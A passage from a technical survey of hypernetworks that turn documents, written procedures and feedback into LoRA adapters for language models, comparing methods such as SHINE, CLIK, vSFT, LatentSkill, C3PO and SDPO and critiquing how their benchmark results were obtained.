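The relative scores on long documents range from 0.857 to 0.481, and much of the spread may have little to do with the hypernetwork. The questions in 2WikiMultihopQA are about people and works with Wikipedia pages, many of which a language model has already seen in training. Those in QASPER are about the details of individual research papers. Liu and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3-8B on the same three datasets without any document, and it reached 59% of its score with the document on 2WikiMultihopQA,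 33% on QASPER and 24% on MultiFieldQA. Doc-to-LoRA's relative scores follow the same order. A model that had learned nothing from the document would therefore still achieve a good part of the 0.857, so that score doesn't mean the adapter contains 86% of the document.

The hypernetwork also has to encode the document before anyone asks a question. When Charakorn and colleagues distilled each QASPER paper using the test question itself, the adapter reached 0.945, so an adapter can hold the answer to one question about a research paper. It is harder to hold the answers to all the questions someone might ask, using a hypernetwork trained on texts of at most 2,344 tokens. On MultiFieldQA, ordinary distillation with 25 questions did better than Doc-to-LoRA but took several minutes per document.

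Results also depend on the base model. With Mistral 7B, Doc-to-LoRA worked on short passages, but on long documents it was no better than the base model without the document. Ordinary distillation also failed on long documents with this model, and Charakorn and colleagues have no explanation.

### SHINE links the layers

Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's adapter from the activations at that layer, which depend only on the layers below. In ordinary training, by contrast, backpropagation computes the change to a shallow layer using information from the deeper ones. *SHINE* (Liu et al.) lets information also flow from deep layers to shallow ones before the hypernetwork outputs any weights.

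The method appends 148 learned vectors, called memory tokens, to the document. The base model, Qwen3-8B, processes the document and the memory tokens together, using an extra adapter that is active only during this step. The method keeps the memory tokens' activations at each of the 36 layers, which form a grid with 36 rows and 148 columns. A four-layer transformer then processes this grid, alternating between attention along the columns, which links the layers of the base model, and attention along the rows, which links the memory tokens within a layer.

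*SHINE* cuts its final grid into pieces and reshapes them into A and B, so it needs no output head. A rank-8 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of one layer of Qwen3-8B has 606,208 numbers, exactly as many as 148 vectors of 4,096 numbers. This design avoids both the very large output layer and the narrow bottleneck of Text-to-LoRA.

*SHINE* also learns from correct answers rather than from the teacher's probabilities. In the first training phase, which uses 6 billion tokens of text, the base model has to reproduce a document from the generated adapter alone, or complete a document after the hypernetwork has received all but the last 10–30% of it. The second phase uses questions with reference answers.

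Liu and colleagues tested it on conversations of 15 questions about one set of web passages. With the adapter, the F1 score was 55.6, compared with 69.4 for the base model with the passages in its prompt and 23.2 without them, so the adapter closed 70% of the gap between those two baselines. An adapter trained separately on five conversations about the same passages scored 33.0.

On some other datasets, *SHINE* scored higher than the prompted base model, for example 60.2 against 48.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. That comparison favours *SHINE*, because its second phase included that dataset's training split, while the base model had no such training in the expected answer style.

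Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test by surrounding each SQuAD passage with irrelevant ones. The adapter's score fell from 63.6 with the original short passages to 53.4 at 512 tokens, 44.5 at 1,000 and 37.5 at 2,000. The base model with the text in its prompt scored about 85 throughout. It can look for the relevant passage once it has the question, whereas the adapter has to divide its capacity among all the passages in advance.

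To handle chunks that refer to earlier ones in longer documents, a variant of *SHINE* processes chunks in order, and each chunk's result influences how the base model reads the next. After training on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, it closed between 16% and 34% of the gap to the prompted model on five sets of questions about long documents. It closed 85% of the gap on meeting summaries, so the gist of a long text seems much easier to put into an adapter than its details.

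### CLIK generates the adapter as a whole

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CLIK, a generator built for Qwen3-4B. CLIK starts from the adapter, which it divides into 2,592 equal pieces, 72 for each of 36 layers. Each piece begins as a learned vector that marks its layer and its position within the layer. Twelve transformer blocks then refine all the pieces together. In every block, a piece exchanges information with the pieces in the same position at other layers, with the other pieces of its own layer, and with the base model's activations for the document. The document affects the result only through the last of these exchanges. The training objective is context distillation, as in Doc-to-LoRA.

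Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same base model and the same web texts, and had all three systems generate rank-16 adapters for the same matrices. They ran six question-answering tests, as well as tests on invented facts, which the base model cannot know. In one of these, the texts describe fictional entities. In another, two copies of a passage differ in a single invented fact, and a system succeeds only if the adapters for both copies give the right answer.

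| | Average F1, six tests | Fictional entities, % correct | Both copies correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without the text | 16.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 44.9 | 22.8 |
| *SHINE* | 21.2 | 54.6 | 34.9 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 67.4 | 56.3 |
| Base model with the text | 50.4 | 91.4 | 88.6 |

Doc-to-LoRA scores so poorly in the first column mostly because its answers are long. F1 combines recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer, with precision, the share of the model's answer that appears in the reference. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's recall was close to CLIK's (79.1 against 81.7), but its precision was about half as high (20.2 against 39.4). Its answers usually contained the right words along with many others, even though the prompt asked for the answer only. The questions in Doc-to-LoRA's original training came with similar instructions, but those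 used to retrain it did not. CLIK was also trained without them, so its shorter answers are a real advantage, but they are not evidence that it absorbs much more of the text.

The invented facts are better evidence for that, and CLIK has a large lead on them. But all three systems still fall far short of reading the text. CLIK's adapter failed to answer about a third of the questions on fictional entities correctly, even though the generator had just processed the text.

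One experiment may help explain why CLIK does better. Zhong and colleagues removed the links between pieces while keeping the generator about the same size. Without the links across layers, the average F1 fell from 30.0 to 27.6. Without the links within a layer, it fell to 19.8, and without either, to 11.4. These results support Liu and colleagues' objection to generating the pieces separately, though for CLIK the links within a layer mattered far more than the links across layers that motivated *SHINE*.

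The second experiment varied the size of the generators. Enlarging Doc-to-LoRA and *SHINE* to CLIK's one billion parameters barely changed Doc-to-LoRA's score but raised *SHINE*'s to 25.3. A half-size CLIK scored 23.7, higher than the original *SHINE*, which is about as large. Zhong and colleagues conclude that CLIK's lead comes from its architecture. But CLIK does much more computation per parameter. The enlarged *SHINE* and the half-size CLIK took almost the same training time, about 23,600 GPU-hours, and *SHINE* scored 1.6 points higher. *SHINE* was also trained without its first phase, on reproducing documents.

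A reduced version of CLIK generates only the B matrix for the last feed-forward matrix of each layer and shares the rest of the adapter between documents, which cuts the generated numbers from 21.2 million to 1.47 million. It took less training time than any other system and still averaged 26.4, so most of what is specific to a document apparently fits into that one set of matrices. Scores fell most on questions that require combining several facts.

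Zhong and colleagues also tried to update an adapter without reusing the original text. They replaced CLIK's learned starting vectors with the old adapter's weights and gave the generator only the new text, which was the latest turn of a conversation. Without extra training for this task, F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. For now, when a page of the manual changes, it is better to generate the adapter again from the full text.

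### A base model with 284 billion parameters

The base models described so far have at most 8 billion parameters. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, the largest base model used before had 14 billion.

Training a hypernetwork involves running the base model at every step, which is slow when the base model is this large. The Internalizer therefore keeps about 90% of its parameters in a central part that works with any base model. Thin entry and exit layers convert between a particular base model's widths and the central part's fixed widths. The central part receives each layer's position as a fraction of the model's total depth, so positions in a 24-layer model and a 93-layer model are on the same scale. Devine and colleagues first trained it with five models of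 1 to 3 billion parameters and then attached it to the large one. In a small trial with 64-token documents, the share of correctly predicted tokens rose above 90% with the pretrained central part, but stayed below 75% after the same number of steps with a hypernetwork trained from scratch.

The rest resembles Doc-to-LoRA, with cross-attention, 512-token chunks and adapters joined along the rank dimension. Two changes address the side effects of adding chunks. Each chunk begins with a tag that identifies the document and the chunk's position in it, which preserves the order. The hypernetwork also generates one extra block that does not depend on the document, so a correction that every adapter needs can go there once instead of being added again with each chunk.

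Training uses a single task. The prompt is always "Reproduce the document.", and the base model has to output the text with the adapter as its only source. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the base model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it. Accuracy depends heavily on document length. The table shows the percentage of correct tokens for 32 documents, each cut to five different lengths.

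| Length in tokens | Chunks | With the adapter | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 93.1 | 67.8 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 86.9 | 64.6 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 25.4 | 67.6 |

Training used at most eight chunks per document. With 16, the adapter barely helps, and with 32 it makes the model's predictions much worse. Doc-to-LoRA also trained on at most eight chunks for its needle test, yet it worked with 40, probably because the task is different. In a needle test, only one chunk contains anything worth storing, so the updates from the others can be close to zero. Reproducing a whole document requires every chunk to contribute, and 32 full-strength updates add up to a much larger change than any the hypernetwork produced in training.

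### Predicting the next word and answering a question

The 84.9% is a teacher-forced accuracy. The model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong.

Suppose a manual contains the sentence "Replace the water filter every nine months", and the model predicts every word correctly except "nine". If each word is one token, its teacher-forced accuracy is six out of seven, or 86%, but it gives the wrong answer when a customer asks how often to replace the filter. A model can guess many of a document's words from grammar and general knowledge, which is how the base model reaches 63.4%. Names and numbers are harder to guess, and they are what people ask about. For this reason, Devine and colleagues gave extra weight in training to tokens that the model still got wrong, but they report only the overall accuracy.

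Errors also accumulate when the model generates text without correction. If each token had an independent 84.9% chance of being right, the chance of writing 20 in a row without an error would be about 4%. Real errors cluster in difficult passages, so that figure is too low for easy ones. But after a wrong word, the model continues from its own mistake, which teacher forcing never tests.

A question also gives the model a different cue from the reproduction task, where the words "Replace the water filter every" come directly before the missing number, as they do in the document. If a customer asks "When is the next filter due if I changed it in March?", the model has to find the interval without those words and add it to the date.

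*SHINE* gives a rough indication of how far apart the two abilities can be, because its first training phase uses nearly the same task as the Internalizer's. After 40% of that phase, *SHINE* reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 1.32, where 1 is perfect prediction. The Internalizer reached about 1.7, though on other texts and with another base model. *SHINE* then had a second training phase on questions, but its F1 score was still 14 points below that of the base model with the text in its prompt. Devine and colleagues have not yet trained or tested the Internalizer on questions.

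## Turning feedback and written procedures into adapters

A hypernetwork for documents learns to make facts available when someone asks about them, but a written procedure has to influence what the model does without such a question. For example, if the text says to wash vegetables before storing them, the model has to go to the sink before it puts them away.

The two abilities are quite separate. *vSFT* applied Doc-to-LoRA's trained hypernetwork to tasks in which a model has to act, and the success rate was close to zero until the hypernetwork was retrained.

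Many of these tasks come from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. A language model acting as an agent gets an instruction such as "put a clean tomato in the microwave". It outputs one action at a time, such as "go to fridge 1", and receives a short reply. Charakorn and colleagues suspected that Doc-to-LoRA treats every later question as being about the document. If so, it would fail in ALFWorld, because an agent makes no progress when it talks about its instructions instead of issuing a valid action.

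### From a failed attempt to a new adapter

The name *vSFT* stands for "verbally supervised fine-tuning", although the method uses no gradient descent once the hypernetwork is trained. It works in a loop:

1. The hypernetwork turns the system prompt, a few worked examples and any stored feedback into a rank-8 adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with this adapter. Its own prompt contains only the task and the events of the current attempt.
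3. If the attempt fails, a supervisor model reads the record of it, together with a solved example of another task, and writes a diagnosis. One part is a skill that should help with other tasks too, and the other is a reflection on this particular failure.
4. The software adds the diagnosis to a queue and returns to the first step, for up to ten attempts.

The supervisor can be the same model as the agent or a stronger one.

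An invented run of the tomato task shows two rounds of feedback. In the first attempt, the agent finds the tomato on countertop 1 and puts it straight into the microwave. The tomato is dirty, so the task isn't solved, and the agent runs out of steps. The supervisor writes: "If the task asks for a clean object, wash it at a sink first. This time the tomato from countertop 1 went into the microwave unwashed."

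The hypernetwork reads this along with the original text and generates a second adapter. The agent now takes the tomato to the sink and washes it, but then tries to put it into a closed microwave. The simulation returns "Nothing happens", and the agent repeats the action until the attempt ends. The supervisor adds, "Open a closed container before putting anything in it. Do not repeat an action that had no effect." The hypernetwork generates a third adapter from both diagnoses, and the agent washes the tomato, opens the microwave and finishes the task.

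The software discards the second adapter and applies the third to the original weights, so a bad adapter cannot damage later ones. The text is the lasting record, and someone can correct it before generating the adapter again. However, the queue keeps only the most recent entries. If it had room for just one, the third adapter would reflect the advice about the door but not the advice about washing.

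### Training on successful attempts

To collect training data, the researchers ran the agent with Reflexion, an older method that uses the same cycle of attempts and written feedback but keeps the feedback in the prompt. The agent made 10,712 attempts on ALFWorld's training tasks. For each task it eventually solved, the researchers kept only the successful attempt and split it into steps. Each training example consists of the text c (system prompt, worked examples and feedback), the task and history q up to that step, and the action a that the agent took.

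The hypernetwork receives c, the agent receives q, and the loss is

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_s log π(a_is | q_is; H_φ(c_i))

where i runs over the solved tasks, s runs over the steps of each, and N is the total number of steps. π is the probability that the base model assigns to the action when it uses the generated adapter. If that probability is 0.5 for "clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1", the step adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

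This method resembles off-policy context distillation, but the training target is the teacher's chosen action rather than its full probabilities, and the hypernetwork learns only from attempts that succeeded. A small model often ignores the advice in its prompt, so leaving out these failures can produce adapters that make the agent follow advice more reliably than the prompt did.

### What the ALFWorld scores compare

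The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 140 tasks in familiar surroundings (the "seen" split) and 134 in new ones (the "unseen" split). The table gives the average percentage success rate over the two splits. ReAct is a plain prompting method in which the agent alternates between thoughts and actions. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

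| Method | Training on ALFWorld | Attempts per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 1 | 57.2 |
| Reflexion | None | Up to 10 | 78.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Agent | 1 | 56.1 |
| SFT, then Reflexion | Agent | Up to 10 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | Agent | 1 | 84.0 |
| *vSFT*, first attempt only | Hypernetwork | 1 | 64.7 |
| *vSFT* | Hypernetwork | Up to 10 | 92.7 |

The hypernetwork had learned from thousands of attempts at similar tasks, while Reflexion used an untrained agent, so the 13.9-point lead over Reflexion does not show that feedback works better in the weights than in the prompt. SFT followed by Reflexion is a better baseline because it combines training on ALFWorld with ten attempts and written feedback, and the lead over it is 9.6 points.

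The comparison with GRPO is uneven in the other direction. On a single attempt, GRPO beats *vSFT* by 19.3 points. With nine attempts, GRPO's score rose only to 85.8, but the researchers sampled at temperatures of 0 to 0.2, where a model tends to repeat itself. GRPO also received no explanation of its failures. The result is good evidence for *vSFT* when an agent can try again and find out whether it succeeded, but not when it has to get the task right the first time. *vSFT* also needed much less experience than GRPO, which trained on 284,160 attempts.

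The adapter's first attempt was particularly weak on tasks with two objects to move, succeeding about 17% of the time, compared with roughly half for ReAct, which had its instructions in the prompt. Later attempts made up for this, reaching 91.7% on the seen split and 76.5% on the unseen split.

To isolate the later attempts, the researchers compared *vSFT* and Reflexion on tasks that both had failed at first, and *vSFT* went on to solve more of them. The researchers also moved Reflexion's feedback into adapters without rewording it, where it guided the agent better than it had in Reflexion. But every new adapter changes the agent's behaviour somewhat, and some of those changes would solve a failed task by luck. Retries with feedback from an unrelated task would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the diagnosis.

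Some of the prompt's weakness may come from how people write the advice. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gave models hints that ended with the action that completes an ALFWorld task. With two longer formats, the models started with that final action in 51.9–96.5% of attempts, often before they had picked up the object. With a numbered list of actions, they started with it in at most 1% of attempts.

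Larger models also use written feedback better. Qwen3-14B scored 93.5 with Reflexion and no training, slightly more than Qwen3-4B with *vSFT*. A company that can afford the larger model may not need the hypernetwork.

### Shopping, JSON and a merged adapter

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product that meets a description. *vSFT* succeeded on 49.0% of tasks, compared with 30.8% for Reflexion, 44.2% for GRPO and 50.0% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO. On the first attempt alone, *vSFT* succeeded on 24.5% of tasks. Retrying is also less realistic in a shop than in a simulated kitchen, since a real customer would not want an agent to buy nine wrong products before the right one.

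A stronger supervisor helped most when it also supplied feedback for the training data. Success rose from 49.0% to 50.4% when the larger model Qwen-Plus wrote the diagnoses only during the test, and to 59.8% when the hypernetwork had also trained on attempts guided by Qwen-Plus. Among twelve models from four families, the strongest were not always the best supervisors.

The researchers then tested the ALFWorld-trained hypernetwork on JSONSchemaBench, where a model has to write data in a format set by a formal schema. This task is similar to the formatting rule in the earlier examples. The generated adapters produced valid output more often than putting the same instructions in the prompt did, especially on the hardest schemas. They also did better than adapters from the original document hypernetwork. Training on household tasks therefore seems to teach something general about following instructions.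 However, the benchmark checks only the format of the output, not whether the values are correct.

In the standard method, each failed task has its own adapter, and what the agent learned there does not help with the next task. To get a lasting improvement, the researchers merged the adapters from all the solved tasks in one split and tested the result on the other split. The merged adapter did substantially better than *vSFT*'s first attempts. Having Qwen-Plus summarise the feedback into a list of skills for the prompt barely helped. In ALFWorld, the held-out tasks belong to the same six types as the tasks behind the merged adapter, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of tasks.

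### Compiling a written procedure in advance

*vSFT* writes its advice after a failure, but often a good procedure already exists, such as a company's checklist for refunds. *LatentSkill* turns such procedures, which agent developers call skills, into adapters before the agent starts work. Its hypernetwork has the same architecture as *SHINE*'s, and the base model is Qwen3-8B.

Training has two stages. The first uses about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub (around 300 million tokens) and much the same two exercises as *SHINE*'s first phase, reproducing a document and completing one from its beginning. This teaches the hypernetwork to store procedures, but not to make an agent carry them out.

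The second stage uses 737 complete records of OpenAI's o3 model doing tasks, 237 from ALFWorld and 500 from Search-QA, a set of questions that an agent answers with a search tool. For each record, the hypernetwork reads the skill for the task and generates one adapter, which the base model has to use to predict o3's reasoning and actions at every step. Because the adapter stays the same throughout, it has to contain the whole procedure rather than the answer to one situation.

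The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and the share of exactly correct answers on Search-QA, both in per cent. All methods from the full fine-tuning row down used the same o3 records for training.

| Method | Skill in the prompt | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 43.6 | 47.0 | 28.1 |
| Base model with the skill | Yes | 52.9 | 56.0 | 32.6 |
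| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 53.6 | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| One shared adapter | Yes | 45.0 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| A trained adapter per skill | No | 45.7 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Text-to-LoRA | No | 50.7 | 47.8 | 27.7 |
| *SHINE* | No | 59.3 | 61.2 | 34.1 |
| *LatentSkill* | No | 74.3 | 69.4 | 35.6 |

*LatentSkill* leads the prompted base model by 21.4 and 13.4 points on ALFWorld, but that model had never trained on o3's records. It also leads the fully fine-tuned model, which trained on those records and had the skill in its prompt, by 20.7 and 17.9 points, so access to the records does not explain the gain.

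However, the supervision is matched only in the second stage, because the fine-tuned models were not trained on the 171,000 skill documents. This probably matters a good deal, because *SHINE*, which has the same architecture and trained on the same records, scored 15.0 and 8.2 points lower. The fine-tuned baselines are also surprisingly weak. The shared adapter did worse than the untrained model with the same skill in its prompt, so 737 records from another model may have been poor material for ordinary fine-tuning. The score of 74.3 is also flattering because it equals the best result from nine adapter strengths tried on those same tasks.

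On Search-QA, almost all of *LatentSkill*'s advantage over the prompted base model comes from two of the seven question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which also supplied the training records. On the other five, *LatentSkill* averages 34.5 and the prompted model 34.4. The prompted model scores higher on two of those five, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, by 7.8 and 12.8 points respectively.

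The second stage covered only eight skills, five for ALFWorld and three for search. The main tests used new tasks but skills from the same library, so these scores do not show that the hypernetwork can compile a procedure it has never read. The tests with reworded skills and with WebShop, which it did not train on, measure that ability more directly. The method works with more than one base model. With Llama3-8B, it scored 40.7 and 31.3 on ALFWorld, compared with 25.0 and 23.9 when the skill was placed in the prompt.

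*vSFT* lists these ALFWorld results beside its own much higher scores of 92.9 and 92.5, which it reached with up to ten attempts. On its first attempts it scored 61.4 and 67.9, with a base model half the size of *LatentSkill*'s.

### Corrections that spread too far

In ALFWorld, the software can discard an adapter when the task ends. A user's correction is supposed to last, so it matters where else it takes effect. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper that describes this problem, which it calls overgeneralisation. For example, a model that learns from "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may also change how it writes messages to friends, which the user didn't ask for.

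Their remedy, C3PO, trains an adapter for each correction on three kinds of requests. One of their examples tells the model to answer specific Python questions with code alone:

- In scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python". The correction applies.
- Near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" The request mentions Python, but code alone would be no answer.
- Out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" The correction has nothing to do with the request.

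GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope requests, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing collection. For each in-scope request, the base model writes an answer y⁻ without the correction and then revises it into y⁺, which follows the correction. For the other requests, it just answers as usual. The loss is

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

The first term uses direct preference optimisation, a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. For one pair, it is

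−log σ( log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

where π₀ is the base model, π is the model with the adapter, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss drops to 0.22. The other two terms are ordinary fine-tuning on the base model's own answers, which holds the adapter to the old behaviour wherever the correction does not apply.

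Stephan and colleagues tested 100 corrections on Mistral 7B. The table's first column shows how much better the model follows the correction where it applies, and the second shows how much the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. The combined score averages the first number with one minus the second.

| Method | Follows the correction (higher is better) | Changes elsewhere (lower is better) | Combined |
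|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with near- and out-of-scope requests | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference training on in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Although the prompt told the model to apply the correction only where it was relevant, the correction spread more than with any other method except unrestricted preference training. Adding the other requests to context distillation halved the spread but also weakened the correction. C3PO weakened it much less. Stephan and colleagues also tried a stronger restriction, making the adapter match the base model's full probabilities on unrelated requests instead of training it on the base model's answers. That adapter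 followed the corrections substantially less well.

Mistral 7B is an old model, but newer ones can also apply a preference where it isn't relevant. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user with a stored preference for single-origin pour-over coffee asks for advice on ordering at a market stall. In the second situation, the user's wristband has just enough credit for the self-serve urn, but Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

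The models applied the preference in both situations in 71.0–92.0% of pairs and got both answers right in only 3.6–18.3%. When they chose from four prepared replies instead, they got 23.6–66.4% of pairs right, so part of the problem is that they sometimes recognise the distinction but don't act on it when writing an answer. Another language model graded the written answers, and Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer hedged between two options. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, also treats preferences used in the wrong context as a central challenge.

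An adapter or hypernetwork trained by context distillation can learn to apply a correction where it doesn't belong, because its teacher is the prompted model. If the teacher recommends another coffee shop to a customer with no credit left, a perfect student will do the same. C3PO avoids this by first sorting requests by whether the correction applies, then using the unprompted model's answers where it doesn't. The losses of *vSFT* and *LatentSkill* have no such term. Every training example pairs a text with a task it was meant for, so the hypernetwork is never trained to generate an adapter that leaves the model's answers to other requests unchanged.

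Restricting where a correction is stored does not reliably limit its side effects either. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), researchers allowed two small models to edit either all of their own text or only one relevant module after a failure. The narrower edits broke 0.6 percentage points fewer correct answers with Qwen3-4B, a difference small enough to be noise, and 2.4 points more with Phi-4-mini.

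### Distilling the feedback on each answer

C3PO needs a new set of requests for every correction. Another line of work trains directly on the answer that provoked the feedback. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early studies used the critique only to produce a revised answer, then trained on the revision. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), skips the revision. It has the model write an answer y, collects feedback f on it, and then runs the same model over y with f in the prompt. The loss is the reverse KL objective from on-policy context distillation, with f in place of the fixed text c.

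In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives most of the answer's tokens about the same probability as before but gives "+ 1" a much lower one. If that probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio would be −2.2, a strong penalty on that token, while tokens whose probability barely changed would get almost no penalty. Reinforcement learning with a single reward would have penalised every token in the answer equally.

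SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on 131 LiveCodeBench programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. GRPO reached 41.2%. The feedback during training came from half of each problem's tests, while the final score used all of them. The model's average on four benchmarks of other abilities fell slightly less with SDPO (from 43.5 to 42.4) than with GRPO (to 41.8).

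The method works only if the model can interpret the feedback. It did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback may teach the model nothing useful. The kind of feedback also matters. When training was stopped earlier, the model reached 39.9% with the program's output alone, 42.6% with one of its own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Repeating the failed answer in the teacher's prompt lowered the last score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to that answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that full reference solutions are the least useful text to give the teacher, because they encourage shortcuts that the student cannot use without the solution. Critiques that point to the error helped.

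In the section on context distillation, letting the teacher change during training helped in one study and ruined the results in another. Based on these experiments, the outcome seems to depend on how fast the teacher changes. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current student as the teacher, training eventually broke down, with a best score of 36.1%. Training reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two versions of a teacher that followed the student slowly.

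One test of SDPO compared updating the weights with keeping feedback in the prompt. It used nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves and allowed each method 2,750 attempts. SDPO, which updated the weights after each batch of attempts, found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Keeping the feedback in the prompt produced a solution in 35.6% of runs, fewer than the 41.5% for independent attempts with no feedback. The prompt could hold feedback from about 1,000 attempts, after which the oldest entries dropped out.

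*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's next message as feedback. If a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence and replies "I said YES or NO only", the method penalises the extra words. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.9 to 85.0. The method can also teach a model one user's preferences. After Qwen3-4B trained on only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original model more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference.

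The method largely ignores messages that are not feedback. If the user replies to a draft email with "What is 27*4?", the model's probabilities for the draft hardly change, so the weights hardly change either. This filters out messages that are irrelevant to the previous answer, but it does not stop relevant feedback from affecting later requests where it doesn't apply. After "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Just". Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to become more formal in work emails, but the loss does not limit the change to them, and their benchmarks would not show whether birthday messages became stiffer too. They also warn that the method cannot distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to train the model into unsafe behaviour.

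## Testing where a generated adapter fails

Generated adapters are mostly tested on requests that match the text they were generated from. To find where an adapter fails, an engineer has to break that match on purpose, by changing either the text given to the hypernetwork or the requests given to the adapted model.

Every test includes the same three runs: the base model alone, the base model with the original text in its prompt, and the base model with the adapter generated from that text. Each test then adds a run with one thing changed.

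### Wrong text

An adapter can raise a score even if the text it was generated from contributed very little. An engineer can check for this by generating adapters from a meaningless string and from a text about another task, then using them on the original requests. If they do about as well as the adapter made from the original text, the hypernetwork outputs much the same weights whatever the text.

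Charakorn and colleagues ran this test on the version of Text-to-LoRA that had learned to copy nine trained adapters. The table gives average scores on the nine matching benchmarks for the three hypernetwork sizes.

| Text given to the hypernetwork | L | M | S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description from training | 73.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| New description of the same task | 73.6 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
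| Random string | 68.2 | 68.5 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| Description of another task | 49.1 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 51.4 |

The base model averages 57.8 on these nine benchmarks. (The paper prints 55.8, but that is the average over ten.)

The L and M versions kept about two thirds of their gain over the base model when given random strings. A random string contains no information about the task, so this part of the gain probably comes from something the nine adapters have in common. Seven of the nine benchmarks are multiple choice, and training on that format may account for much of this shared gain.

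Descriptions of other tasks pushed the same two versions more than eight points below the base model. The text does matter, because a good description of the wrong task produces an adapter for the wrong task. Testing only random strings would lead an engineer to underestimate the influence of the text, while testing only other tasks' descriptions would hide how much of the gain needs no description. The S version, by contrast, fell two to four points below the base model with both kinds of wrong text.

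This hypernetwork only had to tell nine known tasks apart. Charakorn and colleagues report the test only for this copying version. The test would be more useful on the version trained end to end, whose adapters beat a single shared adapter by just 1.4 points on unseen tasks.

The equivalent test for documents is to generate the adapter from an irrelevant passage. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) used Doc-to-LoRA to generate adapters from passages on subjects such as bonsai and sourdough bread, then asked 30 questions whose matching documents contained a false answer. The model gave the false answer once, so the false answers in their other tests come from the documents. It gave the true answer 21 times, compared with 24 for the base model without an adapter.

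### Reworded text

To test sensitivity to phrasing, the engineer changes the text's wording, order or formatting without changing its meaning, and generates an adapter from the new version. The engineer also gives the new version to the base model as a prompt, because some paraphrases are worse instructions. The adapter fails the test if its score drops much more than the prompted model's.

*LatentSkill* includes such a test for written procedures. The table gives success rates on the seen split of ALFWorld and exact-match accuracy on Search-QA, both as percentages.

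| Change to the skill text | ALFWorld, in the prompt | ALFWorld, adapter | Search-QA, in the prompt | Search-QA, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Paraphrased | 50.7 | 67.9 | 33.2 | 34.0 |
| Formatting removed | 50.0 | 74.3 | 32.4 | 34.4 |
| Sections reordered | 50.7 | 69.3 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Noise added | 47.9 | 71.4 | 31.7 | 33.7 |

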